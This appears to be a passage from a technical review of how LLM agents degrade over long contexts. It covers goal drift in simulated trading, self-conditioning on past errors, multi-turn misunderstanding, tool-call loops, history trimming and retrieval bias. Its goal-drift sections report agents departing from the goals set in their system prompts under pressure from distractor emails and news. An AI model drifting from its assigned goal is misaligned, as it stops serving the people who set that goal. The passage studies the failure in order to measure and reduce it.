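The original instruction soon becomes a small part of this record. In one experiment described below, 64 steps used over 90,000 tokens, or about 1,400 tokens each. At that rate, a 500-token instruction makes up 26% of the context after one step, 3% after ten and 0.6% after 64.

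As a run goes on, the instruction gets further from the point where the model is writing, and the context gains more examples of the agent's own behaviour. With each function it wrote, McMillan's coding agent became less likely to add a required comment. The growing distance from the instruction could explain this, but so could the agent copying its earlier functions that lacked the comment.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

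Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) each managed a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt gave the goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent read updated prices and bought or sold shares.

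The drift score was the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with the goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in a test run with interference. If the shares were 80% and 60%, the score was 0.2.

In the simpler test, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards a rival goal for 30 steps but never told it to switch. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. A stricter prompt telling the agent to ignore the rival goal completely nearly eliminated the drift.

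The agents had more trouble when they had to switch goals. In this test, they first pursued profit as a means to an end, then had to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a set size. Even with the strict prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps. For all four models, the drift came more from failing to sell old shares than from buying new ones.

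Arike and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two tests to pattern-matching, where a model continues the behaviour it sees in its context. An agent under pressure keeps to its goal if it repeats its earlier choices, but after the goal changes, repeating them keeps it pursuing the old one.

They then tried to separate the effect of pattern-matching from that of distance from the goal. To test distance, they replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with one message that repeated a single token until it was as long as the original. The goal was just as far back, but the context held no examples of seeking profit. Drift was much lower, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old shares. To test pattern-matching, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and results with random strings. Drift grew with the number of these nonsense steps, and the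 models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most again.

The researchers call the evidence for pattern-matching only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. In the nonsense test, an agent that copied the random strings could not call its tools, so it would get the maximum drift score even if it had not adopted a rival goal. The distance test may understate the effect of distance, because a single repeated token is probably easier to ignore than 40,000 tokens of ordinary text.

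### Newer models that inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The goal was profit, while the emails and news favored protecting the environment. Over 30 steps, the newer models showed almost no drift, but GPT-4o mini still drifted. The prompt was more explicit than even the strict one in the original study, which may partly explain why the newer models drifted so little.

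The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the goal and had each newer model take over after step 30. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it in their trades. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. The newer models' good record under pressure may therefore depend partly on having their own earlier good decisions to copy.

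When the inherited run also included a change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the environmental shares that GPT-4o mini had bought. They were not simply copying recent purchases, or they would have kept buying environmental shares. Because they had inherited both a portfolio and a history, giving them the same portfolio with a clean history would show how much the history itself contributed.

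Some of the apparent drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini returned to the goal consistently only when told explicitly in the prompt that the available budget included shares it already held.

A model's own history can have the same effect as a weaker model's. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. The new goal was at the start of the context, and no later message announced the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched too.

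Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent ranked emergency patients and had to place insured patients first. Nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio, but they note that the runs differed in length and that models may favour some goals over others.

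### How past errors lead to new ones

Even a constant error rate makes long tasks hard. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing t steps without a mistake is p^t. With p = 0.99, that chance falls below 50% after 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) showed that the error rate also rises during the task, partly because the model sees its own mistakes.

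The task needed no planning. The prompt listed 100 common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its value to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early slip didn't automatically make all later turns wrong. If the last total was 57 and the next word was worth 10, 67 counted as correct.

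To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of the longer context. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, remained nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. They call this self-conditioning. It resembles few-shot in-context learning, with the model's own mistakes as the examples.

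Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3. With thinking enabled, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning trained the models to solve the task rather than continue the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn afresh. Merely prompting a model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking the Gemma 3 models to check their previous total helped at first, but the checks filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed.

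The running-total task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that earlier errors leading to later ones contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They warn that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks.

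### Conversations that start with a wrong guess

A model can also err by holding on to an early assumption. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, the user might first ask how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mention that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some of them melt.

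When the instruction arrived in pieces, the 15 models performed on average 39% worse than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single list preserved 95% of the original performance, so rewording was not the main problem. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others.

Models often answered before they had enough information. On programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when each model made its first attempt, so differences between the problems could explain part of the gap. Even correct programs were 27% longer at the end of a conversation than when the model received the full instruction at once, which suggests that models kept old assumptions in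 their answers.

In one task, models favored documents from the first turn as well as the last. A user supplied two new documents per turn, and the model updated a summary with citations. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and only 8% each to those from the second and third turns, whereas an even spread would give each turn 12.5%. Models cited documents from the first and last turns most, which resembles the U-shaped curve for documents in a single prompt. The researchers had assigned documents to turns at random, so differences in relevance don't explain the pattern. But the first documents had an extra advantage, because the model had already cited them in every earlier summary and could copy those citations.

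### Repeated actions

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that get stuck in loops. It defines a loop as a repeated tool call with the same arguments and the same result, so the agent learns nothing new. In one run, an agent had to find online servers on a grid and mark each one as visited. It searched three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. Repeating a call to check whether a download has finished doesn't count as a loop, because the answer can change.

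Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models working with shortened histories, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Hard tasks could cause both loops and failures, so the gap doesn't show how much the loops themselves raise the failure rate.

Seeing its latest action can make an agent much less likely to repeat it, even though a loop looks like imitation of the last step. Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B and deleted the record of the latest action and its result. The model repeated that action 48.8% of the time without the record, compared with 3.3% with it. In these cases, the action was a natural next step, and the model avoided repeating it because the record showed that it was already done.

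But forgetting doesn't explain every loop. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history. When its software summarised older steps, about a quarter of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context.

### How much of this is recency

Imitation of recent steps is one of the forms of recency bias described at the start, in which the agent's later behaviour outweighs an earlier instruction that still applies. For example, Qwen3-235B kept seeking profit after its system prompt changed. But this doesn't show that the last few steps count more than the older ones.

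Two results suggest that older steps also matter. In the test with random strings, the latest steps were always nonsense, but drift grew as more nonsense came before them. Sinha and colleagues also tried keeping only the latest turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, and its performance improved significantly as they kept fewer. If only the last answer influenced the model, removing older ones would have made little difference. Neither test is conclusive, because a longer history also puts the instruction further from the next action and is harder for the model to read.

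When a model keeps a wrong guess from the first turn, it gives too little weight to a correction that came later, so the error is not recency bias. Laban and Hayashi provide good evidence of this with a version in which the user restated every piece of the instruction in one final message. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
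|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, all at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The final message contained everything in the list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own failed attempts. An old guess may persist because each new answer copies the previous one, which keeps the guess in recent text. But a strong recency bias would still have favoured the user's final message, because it came after all those answers.

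The stale values described earlier are a similar failure, except that they came from the input, whereas an early guess comes from the model.

To separate the effect of distance from that of the amount of similar text, an experiment would have to change one at a time. Suppose a run has 40 steps, ten of which contain errors. The experimenter could place the ten errors at the start, in the middle or at the end, keeping the length and the number of errors the same. If only the number mattered, later accuracy would be equal in all three cases, but with a recency bias, errors at the end would do the most harm. To test distance, the experimenter could insert neutral text just after the instruction, which would move the instruction further from the current step without adding examples or changing the recent steps.

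The running-total task would suit this experiment because the researchers can place errors anywhere and score each update separately. In the trading simulation, moving early mistakes would change the portfolio as well as the text.

### Restating the goal and varying the format

When an instruction is far back in the context, a simple response is to repeat it near the end. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes how the agent Manus does this. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls. Manus keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it after completing each item, which puts the plan back into the most recent part of the context. Ji reports this from practitioners' experience and gives no measurements.

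The closest measured result is the final restatement in the table above, which recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn helped less but is more practical, because an application rarely knows which message will be the last. Both methods restated the user's own words. A to-do list written by the agent could repeat an early misunderstanding at every step, where the model is most likely to act on it. Copying the original instruction word for word alongside the list would reduce that risk but use some extra tokens.

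Ji also recommends making repetitive histories less uniform. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it tended to repeat similar actions because the context was full of them. The developers now slightly vary the wording, layout and order. This fits the pattern-matching account, but Ji reports no comparison with and without the variations. Varying the layout also might not fix the repetition if the agent is copying its earlier decisions and not just their format.

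### Trimming and summarising the history

Removing old steps takes away bad examples, but it can also take away facts the agent needs. Keeping only the latest turns worked well for the running total because the model needed only the dictionary, its last total and the next word. Sinha and colleagues point out that such a fixed window suits only tasks that don't depend on distant steps.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect on CodeGym, a collection of tasks that agents solve through many tool calls. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The software shortened the history once it exceeded 4,096 tokens.

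| What the agent kept | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Summary of older steps | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Latest steps only | 65.3% | 18.0% | 16.1 |
| Memory searched for relevant steps | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 |

Cutting off the older steps more than doubled the share of runs with a loop, and summarising them nearly doubled it. Adding an explicit list of past actions to the summary didn't help much; these versions still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. The agent needs a record of its past actions to avoid repeating itself, but it may not use that record.

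Ordinary chats depend less on their history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer messages from real conversations with different parts of the history, and GPT-5 compared the answers. Replacing each of the assistant's past replies with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat the full history, and keeping only the last exchange was often enough. Both used roughly an eighth of the text. Removing all the assistant's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it a great deal.

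One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Another is that old replies can mislead. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then later with a different one. The model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new code when the old reply was in its context, but wrote correct code when the reply was removed. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a user says that the second reference in a list doesn't work, and the model needs the old reply to know which reference that is. Deleting every reply would fail there, so they trained a classifier to predict when the model needs its past replies.

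Their results apply to chats, where the user can restate what matters. An agent's past actions have changed files or spent money, and the context often has no record of this apart from the actions themselves. Ji's solution is to remove only what the agent can get back. For example, Manus may drop the text of a web page from its context but keeps the address.

Trimming can also cost more than it saves. Model providers store their calculations for text they have already processed and charge less when a new request begins with the same text. Ji reports that Claude Sonnet in 2025 cost $0.30 per million stored tokens and $3 per million new ones. Changing an early step makes everything after it count as new. With a 100,000-token history, such an edit would raise the cost of reading the history from 3 cents to as much as 30 cents for the next request, unless it also made the history much shorter.

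Ji advises leaving failed actions in the context so that the model learns not to repeat them. Past errors caused new ones in the running-total task, but nothing in that history marked the wrong answers as wrong. When a command fails in Manus, an error message follows it, which gives the model evidence about what doesn't work and not just an example to copy. The deletion test on CodeGym supports keeping such evidence, but a better test would compare the same errors with and without error messages.

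### Choosing which memories to retrieve

Some agents store records of past episodes outside the context and retrieve a few when needed. A common rule scores records by how recent, important and relevant they are. If the recency weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each episode back, the last ten episodes have 65% of the total recency weight over a long history, and an episode 50 places back has 0.5% of the weight of the latest.

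*Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how a shared memory that favours recent episodes can mislead agents managing a mobile network. One agent tries to save energy by reducing bandwidth, and another tries to keep delays short. They may retrieve episodes from quiet periods and miss the setting that failed during the last burst of traffic, then allocate too little bandwidth for the next one. Favouring past successes causes a similar problem, because only the failures show where the safe limit lies.

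The proposed remedy is to make the retrieved records resemble the whole store. Adding a bonus of δ to a record's score multiplies its chance of retrieval by e^δ relative to records without the bonus. If the system retrieves successes four times as readily as failures, a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.39, for failures corrects this imbalance. The bonus can't help if the system has already deleted its records of failures. In a simulated network, the method reduced the researchers' measure of retrieval bias to less than a twelfth of its level in a memory that favoured recent episodes.

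A representative sample of the past is the right aim only while conditions stay the same. After a permanent rise in traffic, recent episodes would be better evidence. Chergui and colleagues simulate traffic that moves between low, medium and high levels at fixed rates, so old episodes stay informative.

### Training against loops

Software can block a repeated call and return the earlier result, but this doesn't stop the model from proposing repeats. With such a blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without one. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own loops. From each run, they took a repeated action as the bad example and the first later action that broke the loop as the good one, so no person or other model had to judge the actions.

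The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the good action more likely than the bad one in the same situation. For each pair, it reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × m)

Here m is how much training has raised the good action's log-probability, minus how much it has raised the bad action's. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.05, controls the strength of the preference. Before training, m is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good action and halves that of the bad one, m is ln 4 and the loss falls to 0.66.

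Training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs of good and bad actions cut the share of CodeGym runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% when histories were summarised, but raised its success rate only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success rates rose more in larger models. Qwen3-32B's rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, while its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%. The bad examples were important, since training Qwen3-8B only to imitate the good actions left loops in 37.7% of runs.

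Loops may have fallen partly because shorter runs gave the model fewer chances to loop. Qwen3-8B's average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.7 after training. Before training, runs with a loop contained 6.5 repeated actions on average, so removing every repeat would have saved only about 3.7 steps per task, averaged over all tasks. The trained model must also have skipped other steps or stopped sooner.

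The benefit also varied between environments. A version trained on several kinds of task cut loops from 22.4% to 1.2% on a web research benchmark without changing accuracy. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, it reduced them only from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.
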